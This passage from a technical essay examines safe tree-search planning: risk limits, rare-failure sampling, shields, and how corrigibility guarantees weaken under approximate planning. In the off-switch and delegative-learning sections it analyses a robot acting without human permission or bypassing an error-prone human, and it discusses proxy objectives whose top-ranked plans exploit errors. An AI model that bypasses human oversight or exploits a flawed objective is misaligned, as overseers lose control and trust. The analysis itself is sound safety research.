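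This protection has drawbacks. Efroni and colleagues' method requires a table with an entry for every state and time step, which is impossible in the large problems that tree search is meant for. Optimism also leads to more exploration than the agent's own beliefs justify. If the new lever has only a 5% chance of being good, an optimistic agent may try it anyway, at an expected loss of 0.225. The loss is small because the agent can go back to the old lever afterwards. If a bad lever ended the run, trying the new one would be worth only 0.5 on average, compared with 5 for staying with the old one.

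## Constraints and risk limits with a finite number of rollouts

An optimistic explorer may try an untested action even if that action could end its run. Designers can rule out such choices by setting a limit on cost or risk, separate from the reward. An exact planner can compute every risk from its model, but a sampling planner has to estimate the risks from the same rollouts it uses to estimate rewards.

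### Three kinds of limit

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The safe route always has a cost of 2. The fast route has a cost of 51 in the 1% of runs where the robot crashes, and a cost of 1 otherwise.

A designer might limit the robot's expected cost, which is 2 on the safe route and 1.5 on the fast one. The problem is then a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximizes its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit Δ. With Δ = 2, the robot may take the fast route. In *Threshold UCT*, Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) call constrained MDPs the leading framework for safe decisions under uncertainty.

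A chance constraint limits the probability of failure instead. A limit of 0.1% rules out the fast route, while a limit of 2% allows it, even if a crash cost 5,000. If failure ends the run at a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, the expected cost equals the probability of failure, so planners for expected cost can also handle chance constraints.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) reflects both how likely and how severe bad outcomes are. At level τ, it is the average of the worst fraction τ of outcomes. On the fast route, the worst 5% of runs are the 1% that crash and another 4% that don't, so the CVaR at τ = 5% is (0.01 × 51 + 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = 11. On the safe route it is 2.

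Entropic risk is another measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. For a random total cost Z, it is

ERM(Z) = (1/β) ln E( exp(βZ) )

When β is close to 0, the entropic risk is almost the expected cost, and a larger β gives high costs more weight. The fast route has an entropic risk of 1.65 for β = 0.01 and 10.1 for β = 0.1. The safe route's entropic risk stays at 2, so the fast route is better for β = 0.01 and the safe route is better for β = 0.1.

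### What a thousand rollouts miss

If an action leads to failure with probability 1 in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 rollouts contain no failure is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A planner needs about 30,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about a million to estimate the failure probability to within roughly 10%. If the penalty for failure is 10,000, the action's expected penalty is 1, but a planner with 1,000 rollouts usually estimates it at 0, and otherwise at 10 or more.

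If none of n rollouts fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. For 800 rollouts, the bound is 0.37%. A planner that took a risk of that size at each of 1,000 decisions would have a 98% chance of failing at least once.

Rare failures are harder to detect deeper in the tree because fewer rollouts follow each sequence of choices. If 30,000 rollouts divide evenly among five actions at every level, and a failure with probability 1 in 10,000 follows one particular sequence, each additional choice in that sequence cuts the number of rollouts that could reveal the failure by a factor of five.

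| Choices before the danger | Rollouts that reach it | Chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 95% |
| 1 | 6,000 | 45% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 11% |
| 3 | 240 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 48 | 0.5% |

UCT concentrates its rollouts on the branch that looks best, which gives a better estimate of the risk there and a worse one everywhere else. If a rollout in that branch then fails, UCT may switch to another branch whose risk it has hardly sampled.

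A planner that picks the action with the best estimates tends to pick one whose risk it has underestimated, just as it tends to pick one whose reward it has overestimated. Suppose one action never fails, while nine others give slightly more reward but fail 1% of the time. After 100 rollouts of each, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the nine has no observed failures. A planner that picks the highest-reward action among those with no observed failures will therefore almost always pick one of the nine.

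Designers who know what causes a failure can use importance sampling, which makes the cause more common in simulation and gives the rollouts that contain it less weight in the averages to compensate. If a failure normally occurs in 1 in 10,000 rollouts and they make it 100 times as common, about 300 rollouts are enough to see it with 95% probability. The technique requires control over the simulator's probabilities, and it doesn't help with causes that nobody has thought of.

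### Putting a price on cost

Jongmin Lee and colleagues adapted tree search to expected-cost limits in 2018 with a planner called CC-POMCP. It builds on POMCP, a version of UCT for problems in which the agent can't observe the full state. As *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022) explains, CC-POMCP alternates between searching for a policy and adjusting a price λ on each unit of cost. The search maximizes

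expected reward − λ × (expected cost − Δ)

After each simulation, the planner raises λ if the estimated cost at the root is above the limit. If the estimate is under the limit, the planner lowers λ, but never below 0.

Suppose an agent can choose a safe job with a reward of 5 and no cost, or a risky job with a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 1, and the limit Δ on expected cost is 0.4. The risky job looks better when the penalty λ per unit of cost is below 5, and the safe job looks better when λ is above 5. The best policy within the limit takes the risky job 40% of the time, for an expected reward of 7. CC-POMCP can find this policy only if λ settles at 5, where the two jobs are equally good after the penalty. Until then, it collects its data with a policy that is too risky or too cautious.

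The Lagrange multiplier, which weights cost against reward, can also be wrong for parts of the tree. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) gives an example where the best sequence of actions requires a different trade-off between reward and cost later, so a search with one multiplier for the whole tree fails to explore it. It proposes giving each node its own multiplier, based on how much of the cost limit remains there.

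If the search and the Lagrange multiplier both converge as the number of rollouts grows, CC-POMCP's planned policy meets the constraint on average. With a finite number of rollouts, it has no such guarantee. Even a good plan for the current decision doesn't ensure that the whole run stays within the cost limit. After each action, the planner must calculate how much cost it can still allow. Kurečka and colleagues show that CC-POMCP's method for this ignores the action's outcome, so it can set a new limit that no policy can meet from the new state.

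### Threshold UCT

Their own planner, Threshold UCT, keeps a Pareto curve of the possible trade-offs between cost and reward at every node. For the two jobs, the curve runs from (cost 0, reward 5) to (cost 1, reward 10). With a limit of 0.4, the planner can take the 40% mixture directly from the curve, without waiting for a Lagrange multiplier to converge.

It also updates the limit more carefully. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where the agent can avoid all cost or to one where a cost of 1 is unavoidable. The expected cost is 0.5, so a limit of 0.5 allows the action. Afterwards, the limit must be 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. If the limit stayed at 0.5 in the first state, the agent could incur that much cost there, raising the expected total to 0.75.

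Kurečka and colleagues prove that if some policy meets the cost limit Δ, then for every ε > 0 there is a number of simulations per decision with which Threshold UCT's expected cost is at most Δ + ε. The theorem doesn't give that number, and it bounds the average cost rather than the cost of each run. If the search stops too early, it can underestimate the risk. When Threshold UCT adds a node, it assumes that the agent could continue from there at no cost, which encourages exploration but can miss dangers just beyond the tree.

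The planner was tested in grids with gold and traps and in a model of Manhattan traffic, with 300 runs for each of several thousand configurations. In Manhattan, where it made about 390 simulations per decision, the average cost was within the limit in about 74% of configurations. Sampling noise may explain some of the other 26%, because a planner whose expected cost equals the limit will average slightly above it in many finite samples. A statistical test indicated that the true expected cost was at most 0.05 above the limit in every configuration.

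CC-POMCP met the limit more often in Manhattan, but it did so by refusing almost all of the available maintenance jobs, and its reward was up to ten times lower. A third planner, RAMCP, considers costs only when it chooses an action, not during the search. On the large maps with a limit above 0, it met the constraint in at most half of the configurations, compared with 80–100% for Threshold UCT.

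### A learned safety critic

Another approach is to learn about dangers before deployment. In *C-MCTS*, Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) train several neural networks to predict each action's future cost, using a simulator that is more accurate than the one used for planning but too slow to plan with. During the search, their planner adds this prediction to the cost already incurred on the path and removes the action if the total exceeds the limit. The planner can therefore use information about rare events gathered over a long training period, instead of relying on a single search to find them.

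The argument that training leads to a policy within the cost limit is a proof sketch. If the networks overestimate a cost, the agent is merely too cautious. If they underestimate it, the agent eventually incurs the cost in the accurate simulator, and the next round of training corrects the estimate. This guarantee is also asymptotic and holds on average. It assumes that training reveals every serious underestimate, but a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 may never occur in the training runs.

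The planner removes an action from the search tree only when the networks' predictions are similar, so an unfamiliar action, for which the predictions differ, stays in the tree. When Parthasarathy and colleagues set a strict standard for agreement, the planner ignored most of the warnings and the average cost exceeded the limit. With a looser standard, the average cost stayed below the limit.

A planner can meet a limit on average and still exceed it in single runs. In RockSample with a limit on the number of sensor measurements, C-MCTS exceeded the limit in fewer runs than CC-POMCP or ordinary search with the best penalty weight, although its average number of measurements was closest to the limit. On three map sizes, C-MCTS also earned more reward with about a thousand simulations per decision than CC-POMCP did with a million, not counting C-MCTS's training. Each test in the main comparison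 used 100 episodes, so even no violations would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 3%.

The critic depends on the accuracy of its training simulator. When the simulator overstated the accuracy of the robot's sensor by up to 32.5%, the agent relied too heavily on its measurements and violated the limit more than when the error was up to 11.7%.

*ConstrainedZero* (2024) applies a similar idea to chance constraints. It extends an AlphaZero-style planner to problems with hidden state and uses a neural network to estimate the probability of failure, so the estimate is subject to the network's errors instead of sampling errors.

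### Why averages hide the tail

The average returns that UCT stores don't measure tail risk. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one action always returns 5 and another returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 5, but the average over the worst half of outcomes (the CVaR at the 50% level) is 5 for the first action and 0 for the second.

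Storing the whole distribution of returns at each action solves this problem, but a planner that works backward through the tree and calculates the CVaR at each step can still overestimate the risk. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of having to cross a damaged bridge, which then has a 10% chance of collapsing and causing a loss of 100. A collapse happens in 1% of runs, so the CVaR for the worst 10% of runs is 0.01 × 100/0.1 = 10. At the bridge, however, the worst 10% of outcomes are all collapses, so the planner calculates a CVaR of 100. At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes all lead to the bridge, so it calculates 100 again instead of 10.

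The static CVaR, which applies to whole runs, is 10, while the nested CVaR is 100. The nested CVaR is much more cautious because it considers the worst cases within the worst cases. Over four random steps at a 10% level, it can depend entirely on an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which 1,000 rollouts usually miss.

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) plans for the static version by adding an imaginary adversary who makes bad outcomes more likely. For a CVaR level of α, the adversary may multiply the probability of any complete run by at most 1/α. In the example, α is 10%, so the adversary can make the bridge certain. This uses the full factor of 10, so the collapse keeps its true probability of 10%. The expected cost is then 10, which is the static CVaR.

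The state has to record how much of the adversary's allowance is left, because the right decision at the bridge depends on it. This makes the tree larger. The adversary can also choose from infinitely many changes to the probabilities, so Rigter and colleagues use Bayesian optimization to pick promising ones to add to the tree.

The agent searches over beliefs, as BAMCP does, and the adversary can also make bad environments more likely than the agent's prior suggests. The resulting policy guards against both bad luck and a wrong guess about the environment. The adversary also makes the search simulate bad outcomes more often, much as importance sampling would, but only once the search has discovered them. The planner clearly outperformed the baselines in two test problems. It improves the tail of the return distribution as much as it can but doesn't enforce a fixed risk limit.

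### Recent guarantees for the tail

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, use a price to enforce a limit on the CVaR of the total cost. For a single limit on the worst share τ of runs, their theorem requires every internal node to have at least

4 ln(2/δ) / (τ²ε²)

visits. If the estimated CVaR is then within the limit, the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For τ = 10%, δ = 5% and ε = 0.1, this is about 148,000 visits per node, and for the worst 1% of runs it is about 15 million. Even these figures may be too low. Each step can cost up to 1, so a long run can cost far more than a short one and is harder to estimate, but the formula doesn't contain the number of steps.

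A second version, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin to the estimated CVaR. The margin is proportional to ε₀/√N, where N is the number of visits to the state and the user chooses ε₀. If the estimate plus the margin is within the limit, the true CVaR is too, with a probability of at least

1 − 2/T² − 2 exp(−2ε₀²)

after T simulations. With ε₀ = 1, this never exceeds 73%, however long the search runs. With ε₀ = 2, it can reach 99.9%, but the margin is twice as large.

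In a driving simulator, the average cost of the worst 10% of highway runs was 0.695 for ordinary search, 0.298 for the first version and 0.236 for W-MCTS. Both new methods also earned more reward. It is less clear whether they met the cost limit, which was 4 for a 20-step run, or 0.2 per step. If the reported costs are per step, W-MCTS slightly exceeded the limit in all four traffic scenarios. If they are totals, ordinary search also met it.

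Trinh and colleagues address the nested CVaR with two planners, CATSO and PATSO, that store a distribution of returns for each action. CATSO sorts the returns into a fixed grid of values, while PATSO keeps the returns themselves. With the polynomial bonus of Shah and colleagues, the expected error in the root's estimated value is of order n^(−1/2) after n simulations. The theorem assumes finitely many outcomes per action and a single best action in each state, and it does not give the size of the constant factor.

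Rounding adds an error whose bound is proportional to the grid spacing divided by τ, so the bound is 100 times as large for the worst 1% of outcomes as for the mean. PATSO has a similar error if it merges returns to save memory. In tests where the action with the best average had a bad tail, both planners did better on the worst runs and had fewer catastrophes than searches that store only averages. These tests measured static CVaR, but the theorem covers nested CVaR.

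### Entropic risk and its convergence result

Entropic risk avoids the conflict between static and nested measures, because the exponential of a sum is a product. If X is the cost of the first step and Y the cost of the rest, then

E( exp(β(X + Y)) ) = E( exp(βX) × E( exp(βY) | first step ) )

The planner can therefore calculate the entropic risk of the later steps first and treat it as a fixed cost when it evaluates the earlier ones. For the damaged bridge with β = 0.05, the entropic risk is 55.1 at the bridge. Using that value at the start gives 18.1, which equals the entropic risk calculated over whole runs. With discounting, the only change is that β is multiplied by γ at each step.

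*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to build a version of UCT that replaces averages with entropic risk. The paper proves that the algorithm's root estimate converges to the lowest possible entropic risk, including when transitions are random. With a polynomial bonus, the error falls as n^(−1/2).

For a single decision, their bound also contains the factor exp(2βR), where R is the largest possible cost. With β = 0.05 and R = 100, this factor is about 22,000. Since the error falls only as 1/√n, offsetting this factor would take almost 500 million times as many simulations.

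Rare events again cause difficulty in practice. Suppose a rollout has a cost of 200 with probability 1 in 10,000 and a cost of 0 otherwise. For β = 0.05, the entropic risk is 23.3, but 1,000 rollouts give an estimate of 0 about 90% of the time.

Santos and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated robot that packs groceries, with 5,000 simulations per decision and a fixed exploration constant instead of those in the theorem. Over 500 episodes, increasing β from 1 to 25 reduced accidents from 40 to 7. They also adapted an older method, which has no convergence proof, to the same objective, and its accidents fell from 40 to 5. The difference between 7 and 5 is well within the statistical error, so the experiment shows the benefit of the risk measure but no advantage for the planner with the proof.

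A known entropic risk (ERM) implies a limit on the probability of failure, although minimizing the risk doesn't enforce a chosen limit. The probability that the cost reaches c is at most exp(β(ERM − c)). For the bridge, this bound is 1.7% at a cost of 100, and the true probability is 1%. The bound requires the true entropic risk. If the rollouts miss the rare event, the estimated risk is too low, and so is the bound computed from it.

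### Shielding

A shield is a filter that removes unsafe actions before the search begins. Unlike the learned critic in C-MCTS, it comes from a calculation that covers every outcome in a model:

1. Start with all states that are not failures.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat until no more states drop out.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes all stay in the set.

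If the agent starts in one of the remaining states and the model includes every possible outcome, the agent never fails, whatever the search budget. Even choosing at random among the allowed actions is safe, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the planner's estimates. The calculation depends on which outcomes are possible but not on how likely they are, so a failure with probability 1 in 10,000 is as easy to exclude as one with probability 1 in 2. Removing actions also makes the tree smaller, which leaves more simulations for the remaining actions.

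A strict shield lowers the agent's reward. In the corridor with the unreliable floor, every "go" from the first two rooms could end in a fall, so the shield allows only "stop" there, and the agent gets 0.4 instead of 0.656. If every action in the starting state could lead to failure, no strict shield exists. A designer could instead allow a small probability of failure, but would then need accurate probabilities and have to account for risks that add up over the run. For example, going all the way through the corridor carries a 19% risk of falling.

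The calculation has to consider every state, which tree search was meant to avoid, but a simplified model is sometimes enough. The large grids of Kurečka and colleagues have about 10¹⁷ states, mainly because each state records which of the 50 pieces of gold are left. The danger depends only on the robot's position, so a shield against traps needs at most 625 states. The simplified model must keep everything that affects safety.

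A wrong model can invalidate the guarantee. In one of Parthasarathy and colleagues' test grids, wind sometimes pushes the agent down by one square, but the fast simulator used for planning ignores it. A shield built from that simulator would let the agent walk directly above an unsafe square. An agent that can't observe its exact state needs a stricter shield, which allows only actions that are safe in every state it might be in.

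Shields also require a precise definition of failure in terms of the model's states. A rule such as "never enter this square" is easy to express this way, but a shield can't prevent harms that the model doesn't represent. For example, it can't stop a planner from misleading a person if the model contains no information about what that person believes.

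## Which safety properties survive approximate planning

A shield still works when the search is poor, because a separate calculation determines which actions the agent may take. Many proposals for safe agents lack this separation. Their proofs show that an ideal agent would behave well because misbehaving would lower its expected reward, so their conclusions depend on the planner detecting the lower reward.

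### Planning in the learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is to first try to prove that an idealized learner behaves well, and then look for an algorithm a real computer can run. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* starts from AIXI, which no computer can run, and lists limited computing resources as the first problem to solve. The time to find an optimal policy for an MDP without special structure grows with the number of states. A world of n objects with m possible states each has mⁿ states, so twenty objects with ten states each give 10²⁰.

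One aim of the agenda is therefore to find environments with enough structure to make planning feasible. Each hypothesis the agent considers should typically have a "computationally feasible approximately optimal policy". One candidate class, compositional polytope-MDPs, builds large environments from small ones by combining parts that don't interact and by arranging processes in a hierarchy of time scales. An algorithm can then find the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, however many states there are. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* presents a learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time without assuming an exact planner, provided the value function is linear in suitable local features.

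An agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true must also plan for what it may learn, so planning for each hypothesis separately isn't enough. According to the agenda, this kind of Bayesian planning is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

The agenda accepts approximate planning in principle, but its theorems can still assume an exact planner. For example, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) analyses a learner that repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and "starts carrying out an optimal policy for this hypothesis".

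### Guarantees about expected value

By the policy loss lemma, approximate planning weakens a guarantee about expected reward in proportion to the average loss per decision.

The lemma covers only the quantity the planner maximizes. Suppose two plans are worth 10 and 9.99 to an agent, and only the second breaks a vase. An exact planner never breaks the vase, but a planner with a simple regret of 0.01 may break it every time.

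Including the harm in the objective helps. With a penalty of 5 for the vase, the second plan is worth 4.99, which is 5.01 less than the first. If the planner chooses it with probability p, its expected loss is 5.01p, so a planner that loses at most 0.01 on average breaks the vase at most 0.2% of the time. In general, if every failure costs at least Δ compared with the best action, and the planner loses at most ε on average, then

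probability of failure ≤ ε/Δ

The bound is useful only if the margin Δ is much larger than the planner's error.

### The margin in the off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that doesn't know whether its plan would be good for a human. If U is the plan's value to the human, the robot can act at once and get U, switch itself off and get 0, or propose the plan and wait. A rational human lets the plan go ahead only if U is at least 0. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is then

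Δ = min( E(U | U > 0) × P(U > 0), E(−U | U < 0) × P(U < 0) )

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the plan is good or harmful. Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 99% and −5 with probability 1%.

| Choice | Plan is good | Plan is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −5 | 9.85 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 9.90 |
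| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is better by 0.05. If the planner's estimates can each be wrong by up to e, the robot is certain to wait only if 2e is below this margin. This requires e to be below 0.025, or about 0.25% of the value at stake. A planner that runs 400 independent rollouts for each of the first two choices would act without permission more than a quarter of the time. Reducing that rate to 1 in 1,000 takes about 12,000 rollouts per choice.

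The planner needs more rollouts as the robot becomes more confident. If the chance of harm is 0.1% instead of 1%, the margin falls to 0.005 and the planner needs about ten times as many rollouts. A robot that learns more about human preferences therefore needs a better planner to keep deferring.

In this game, a solution that takes less computation is to draw a value of U and evaluate every choice on it. Waiting then scores the larger of U and 0, which is never below U, so acting can at best tie. If the robot breaks ties by waiting, it never bypasses the human, even after a single draw.

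Whether a robot defers to a human depends on its model of the human as well as on its search. If the human wrongly stops more than about 0.5% of good plans, acting at once has a higher expected value than deferring, so an exact planner would act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot may prefer to bypass a human who makes too many mistakes. In such cases, better planning makes the robot less likely to defer.

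### Building in a larger margin

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes the margin part of the design. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five objectives: deferring to a human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that gains on the task can't compensate for a safety violation. For a single decision, the probability of failure is at most

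(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_plan + 4 ε_model)

where the Δs are safety margins set by the weights, ε_plan is the planner's loss and ε_model is the largest error in the learned objective. With all three margins equal to 1, a planner loss of 0.01 and no model error, the bound is 3%.

Scaling up all the weights doesn't improve this, because only the size of the margins relative to the range of returns matters. If a designer multiplies the weights by ten, the margins grow tenfold, but so do the simulated returns and the errors in their averages.

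### Guarantees that must hold at every step

Some safety properties are permanently violated by a single mistake. Suppose a planner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a disastrous action at each decision, independently of the others. The chance that it avoids disaster for 10,000 decisions is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. To keep the total risk at 1%, the error rate per decision has to be about one in a million.

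If errors come only from sampling noise, making large errors very unlikely takes fewer samples than it might seem. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, the average of about 1,500 independent draws between 0 and 1 is within 0.05 of its true mean with probability at least 99.9%, and about 2,900 draws raise this to 99.9999%. But extra draws don't correct a wrong leaf value or a biased simulator. Such errors also aren't independent, so an agent may run safely for years and then fail every time it meets a certain kind of state.

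Discounting can hide late failures too. Nayebi extends the guarantee to T steps by assuming that the planner's total discounted reward is within ε_plan of the best. A failure at step t then reduces the total by only about γ^t times the margin, so a policy can have a nearly optimal total and still fail often in later steps. The bound on the failure probability therefore contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

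The theorem also requires each margin to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B bounds the reward in one step. The margins are differences between weights that add up to at most B, so they can be this large only if γ is below 0.1. With γ = 0.05 and ten steps, the factor is about 540 billion, so the bound is useless for any realistic planner.

Tree search can do better here because it replans at every decision. If each decision loses at most ε on average, measured from the current state, and each failure loses at least Δ, the union bound limits the probability of failure over T decisions to Tε/Δ. This bound grows linearly with T instead of exponentially.

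### Traps

Regret theorems for learning agents usually exclude permanent failure by assumption. Kosoy calls a state a trap if reaching it makes regret grow in proportion to time from then on. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 each time it takes action a, while action b leads to a state with no reward forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. No learner can do well in both, because whichever action it takes first leads to a trap in one of them.

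Theorists commonly get around this by either assuming that there are no traps or dividing time into episodes so that a mistake in one doesn't affect later ones. Either way, planning errors become much less serious. With γ = 0.999, an agent that earns a reward of 1 per step has a value of 1,000. If it errs once in 1,000 decisions and each error loses one step's reward, its value falls to 999. If each error instead leads into a trap, its value falls to about 500.

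The algorithms may also be dangerous when the assumption is false. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret in sufficiently general environments eventually enter "every trap they encounter", because they explore at random. A planner with a constant error rate eventually does the same.

Delegative reinforcement learning replaces the no-traps assumption with an advisor who never takes an action that leads into a trap and who takes a long-term optimal action with at least some minimum probability. The agent acts on its own only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still under consideration. Otherwise it lets the advisor choose. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the average loss per step shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4), so a tenfold reduction requires a horizon 10,000 times as long.

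Kosoy's proof assumes an exact planner, but the safety check uses only the hypotheses about the advisor. As long as the true hypothesis is still among them, a poor planner can't lead the agent into a trap. But it can keep choosing safe actions that earn little, which breaks the regret bound.

The limit on how often the agent asks for help may also fail. With an exact planner, a request is informative because the advisor sometimes takes the proposed action under the sampled hypothesis but never takes it under some other hypothesis. A poor planner might keep proposing an action that the advisor never takes under any hypothesis. The agent would then ask for help indefinitely and might learn nothing from the answers.

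### Worst cases over a set of environments

A realistic agent can't expect to have the true environment among its hypotheses, since the world is more complex than the agent. Infra-Bayesianism, another part of Kosoy's agenda, therefore works with sets of environments. It judges a policy π by its expected reward in the worst environment M of a set Φ:

G(π) = min over M in Φ of V_M^π

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* compares this to a zero-sum game against an opponent called Murphy.

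A planner that can't check every environment in Φ may take the minimum over a sample instead. The minimum of a subset is never lower than the minimum of the whole set. So whatever the sampling method, if the planner knows the policy's value in each environment it samples, any error it makes will be an overestimate of the guaranteed reward, which is the unsafe direction.

Suppose a plan earns a reward of 1 in 999 of 1,000 environments and 0 in the other. A planner that checks 100 of them at random has a 90% chance of missing the bad one and reporting a guaranteed reward of 1 instead of 0. For a Bayesian agent that considers all 1,000 equally likely, missing the bad one changes the estimated expected reward by only 0.001.

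Choosing among plans makes this worse. Suppose one plan earns 0.9 in every environment, while ten others each earn 1 in every environment but one, where they earn 0. Each of the ten fails in a different environment. The sample almost certainly misses at least one of these ten environments, so the planner picks a plan whose guaranteed reward is 0.

Random errors within each environment have the opposite effect, because the minimum of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. The two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

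The sampling problem does not arise if Φ contains all probabilistic mixtures of a dozen environments, because the worst case for a fixed policy is always one of the original dozen and the planner can check each of them. The robust planner of Leurent and colleagues does this for a finite list of models. For other sets, the planner needs a proven limit on how much a policy's value can change between a sampled environment and its neighbours. It can then subtract that limit from the lowest sampled value.

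### Bounds and safe defaults

A planner that keeps upper and lower bounds on its values, such as forward search sparse sampling, can detect when it hasn't searched enough. A designer could let a robot in the off-switch game act on its own only if the lower bound for acting exceeds the upper bound for waiting. If the budget runs out first, the robot waits, so a smaller budget makes it wait more often. After 400 independent rollouts per choice, the 99% confidence interval for acting extends about 1.2 in each direction, far more than the margin of 0.05, so the robot waits.

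However, the bounds may almost never be tight enough for the agent to act. With 800 expansions, two actions and γ = 0.9, optimistic planning guarantees only that regret is below 3.9 out of a possible 10 in the worst case. An agent that required regret below 1 might have to use its default for most decisions. The bounds also cover only search errors, so they can be tight around a wrong value if the simulator is wrong.

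In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut treats detecting unfamiliar situations as a separate research question. Researchers have studied it extensively for image classifiers but less for agents, where Plaut sees the greatest safety risks.

The default action has to be safe as well. Stopping may be safe for a robot arm in a warehouse but not for a car in fast traffic. Handing control to a person requires someone who is ready to take over at any moment and understands the situation the agent's earlier actions have created. The learning-theoretic agenda also proposes the Expanding Safety Envelope, in which the agent can discover new safe actions step by step. With a rich prior, this discovery can at best be approximate.

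### Improving on a trusted policy

A more modest aim is to do at least as well as a trusted policy. The agent estimates the reward from taking a different action now and then returning to the trusted policy. It departs from that policy only if the estimated gain is more than twice the error bound. As long as the estimates stay within that bound, the resulting policy is at least as good as the trusted one from every state.

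Estimating an action's value under a fixed policy takes far less computation than planning for the best policy, because the agent doesn't have to maximize over later actions. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, about 72,500 rollouts per action give an estimate within 0.1 of the true value, with a one-in-a-million chance of a larger error. Sparse sampling needs about 10¹³³⁷ simulator calls for its guarantee at the same discount factor.

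The improvement may be small. In the corridor with the unreliable floor, an agent that chooses by coin flips earns 0.396 on average. One round of improvement raises this to 0.4 in the first room, where the best policy earns 0.656. The learning-theoretic agenda suggests a similar yardstick for approximate Bayesian planning:

(value of the policy − value of the base policy) / (best possible value − value of the base policy)

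In the earlier lever example, always pulling the old lever was worth 5 and the best policy was worth 5.6, so a policy worth 5.3 would score 0.5.

A planner can improve on a trusted policy's average return and still introduce a new risk. If the trusted policy has avoided some rare disaster, a change that earns slightly more may allow it, and even 72,500 rollouts would probably miss an outcome with a probability of one in a million. To preserve the trusted policy's safety record, a designer must include the disaster in the objective and make sure the simulations contain it.

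### Is worst-case analysis too pessimistic?

The worst bounds come from artificial environments, such as the hidden-leaf tree and the D-chain. Planners often do much better in practice because real environments have regularities. A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* claims that deep reinforcement learning algorithms satisfy regret bounds for a prior that nobody yet knows how to describe. If so, useful guarantees may exist for realistic environments, though theorists haven't found them.

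Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, defends the theoretical approach by arguing that people should avoid in practice whatever is already inefficient for ideal agents, because real agents may malfunction or refuse to cooperate. Applied to worst-case planning time, this rule would exclude too much, including the search in AlphaZero, which plays extremely well although its worst case is astronomically slow.

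A better defence of worst-case guarantees is that some processes seek out worst cases. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists an adversary's worst-case prompt as one reason a model that did well in training might act unsafely. A program trained to beat the Go engine KataGo found positions that ordinary opponents rarely reach. A planner also selects for its own overestimates whenever it takes the maximum of its value estimates.

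Where nothing selects for errors, a measured error rate can replace a proven bound if the test is large enough. To show with 95% confidence that a planner makes a disastrous choice in fewer than one in a million decisions, a designer needs about 3 million independent test decisions with no disastrous choices, under the same conditions in which the agent will operate.

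## Whether limited search makes an agent a milder optimizer

So far, limited search has mostly weakened safety guarantees, but it could also make an agent safer if the agent's objective is slightly wrong. The plans that score highest under a wrong objective may be the ones that exploit the error, and a planner that samples only a few plans is less likely to find them.

Suppose a proxy objective ranks plans correctly, except that the 0.1% it ranks highest are worthless. Every other plan is worth its percentile, on a scale from 0 to 1. A planner draws n plans at random and carries out the one the proxy ranks highest.

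| Plans sampled | Chance of choosing a worthless plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 800 | 55% | 0.45 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.01 |

The planner does best with about 31 samples. An exact planner would always choose a worthless plan.

### Mild optimization and quantilizers

Mild optimization means pursuing an objective without pushing it to its maximum. *Mild optimization*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of an AI that has to paint one car pink and stops once it has done so. Capping the objective isn't enough to produce this behaviour. If the AI gets the maximum score of 1 when one car is pink, it can still go to extreme lengths to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. Requiring only a 95% chance of success allows a mild plan but doesn't rule out an extreme one.

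Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise rule, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer uses a base policy that people trust, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probability under the base policy.

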